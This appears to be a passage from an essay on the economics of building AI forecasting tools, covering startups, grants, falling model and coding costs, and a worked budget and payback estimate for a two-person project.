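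The other founder, Theo Summer, had built a forecasting tool on GPT-4 some years earlier and abandoned it because its arithmetic was so bad. In 2025 he built the same thing again, and it won Metaculus's autumn tournament. If the design really was the same, the model was the limit the first time. But search services had also improved, and Summer presumably had too. Agarwal also has money in the company.

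FutureSearch's founders had forecasting experience. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was chief technology officer at Metaculus and built Google's internal prediction market, and FutureSearch lists two more senior staff who came from Metaculus. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that FutureSearch raised $5.79 million in December 2024. Less is known about Cassi's finances. F4 Fund lists it among an investment firm's holdings, where it is described as forecasting "50% more accurately than humans". On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's best system scored only slightly higher than the superforecasters, though the claim may be true of ordinary people.

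At least one company in the field is building its own models instead of using other people's. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million to do this. That is about twice Mantic's latest round and far more than a charity would give a small team.

Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds have been the quickest customers because they can turn a good forecast into money straight away. So companies have much more reason to improve forecasts of oil prices than forecasts of whether a charity's programme will succeed.

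### Small grants and strategy tools

Strategy tools have attracted money too, including $2 million that Principle (2026) announced for software that maintains running models of a company, its competitors and its regulators, and simulates how they would respond to hundreds of possible strategies. Its chief executive says people often object that they could just use ChatGPT, and he answers that ChatGPT doesn't remember a customer's company or its rivals. But the makers of general models can add memory. Principle mentions trials with large companies and governments but gives no accuracy figures. The Freeciv tests showed that a model can simulate a strategy convincingly and still get the size of its effects badly wrong.

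Charitable funding is smaller. Two fellows on the Future of Life Foundation's AI for human reasoning programme would together have received $50,000 to $100,000 for twelve weeks. AI Impacts, a research group, offered $25,000 in prizes for its 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy. Such prizes can fund arguments about what to build, and fellowships can fund prototypes, but neither pays anyone to fix a prototype when a website changes its layout or a company retires the underlying model.

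Forecasting has a better record of keeping tools in use, because tournaments give their owners a reason to maintain them. Nostreambot, a bot by Jan Flatley-Feldman, came 9th in autumn 2025 and 11th the next spring. Flatley-Feldman reviews its biggest misses every month with a coding agent. The code is open source, so a new team could start from a bot that has already outperformed most of its competitors.

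### Cheaper models and cheaper programming

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If forecasting followed the same trend, a forecast that cost $1.40 in autumn 2025 would cost about 11 cents a year later at the same quality. Competing teams won't see their bills drop that much, because their rivals will spend the savings on stronger models, but people building a tool that only has to be good enough can keep the savings.

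Programming has become cheaper as well. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in three and a half months. One engineer, with a team's support, did most of the work, and the AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

Coding agents are well suited to rewriting a program because the old version shows what the new one should do. A new forecasting scaffold has no earlier version to copy. Some developers in the spring survey let a model experiment on part of their system and used a program to score the results, but their bots did no better than the others (a correlation of 0.04). Agents can write the scaffold with little effort, but the team still has to find out whether it works.

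### A budget for two people

Suppose two people spend six months building a tool that forecasts questions for charities and small public bodies. These are the assumed costs:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Two people at $100,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Taxes, accounting and other overheads | 20% of pay | $20,000 |
| Testing on past questions | 5 versions × 1,300 questions × $1.40 | $9,100 |
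| Forecasts for early users | 100 questions, updated weekly for 26 weeks, at $1.40 | $3,640 |
| One Metaculus tournament | 300 questions at $1.40 | $420 |
| Coding agents | 20,000 lines at 30 cents | $6,000 |
| Trial with users | 100 people at $60 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$145,160** |

The pay is in the range of $70,000 to $120,000 a year that FutureSearch advertised when it had six staff. The test uses 1,300 questions because Turtel and colleagues needed about that many to confirm a small difference in Brier score. The price per line is twice GitHub's, to allow for false starts. The overheads, the size of the program and the payment to participants are guesses. Bean and colleagues paid their participants far less, but participants in this program would bring their own decisions and report back later.

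Pay and overheads are 83% of the total cost, and calls to forecasting models are 9%. If model prices fell 13-fold, the project would save only about $12,000, or 8%. Employing one fewer person would save much more, and team size had almost no correlation with score in the spring survey (0.02).

The two people would work about 2,000 hours between them. Building a competitive forecaster might take only about 4% of that time, since everyone in the autumn survey who put in 80 hours won a prize, and some top-ten bots took less than 40. A team that wants only a forecaster could copy an open-source bot. Metaculus also has its own tool, Autocast, which Hanania says can forecast any question you want.

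The remaining hours could go to questions that tournaments don't cover, such as whether an organisation's project will finish on time. Metaculus found no study that tests bots on such internal questions with the organisation's private documents. It thinks fitting forecasts into people's work is now a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Companies' earlier internal prediction markets failed because good questions were hard to write, the upkeep took time and the results caused friction among staff. A bot can write the questions and do the upkeep, but it probably can't do much about the friction, such as when a manager objects to a low forecast for her project.

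The way the forecasts are written also needs work. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

### If a new model catches up

Metaculus estimates that scaffolding is worth nine months. If that is the average time before a general model catches up, with a one-in-nine chance each month, a scaffolded tool would have roughly a 70% chance of still being ahead after three months, 49% after six and 24% after a year.

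If users take three months to adopt the tool, they can expect about 6.3 months of use before it loses its advantage:

(8/9)³ × 9 ≈ 6.3

To repay $145,160 in that time, the tool would have to be worth about $23,000 a month to its users. If ten organisations used it, each would have to gain $2,300 a month from better forecasts, which is plausible for a trading firm but harder to imagine for a small charity. With an average lead of five months, the required value rises to about $57,000 a month.

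These figures assume that the tool keeps its old model. The team could switch to the new one and rerun the 1,300 test questions for $1,820, though it would need fresh questions if the new model's training data included the old ones. The switch is worth testing because results varied so much among developers who upgraded. The team can then drop any scaffold steps that no longer help.

If half the budget went into work that stays useful when models change, such as a set of resolved questions, records of what users decided and agreements to use their private data, the tool would need to be worth only about $11,500 a month while it stayed ahead.

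A much smaller version of the project, with 80 hours of work at $50 an hour and one tournament entry, would cost $4,420. On the same assumptions, the tool would repay this at about $700 a month. The two people could start with this version, give the forecasts to a few organisations, and apply for the larger sum if any of them kept asking for more forecasts.
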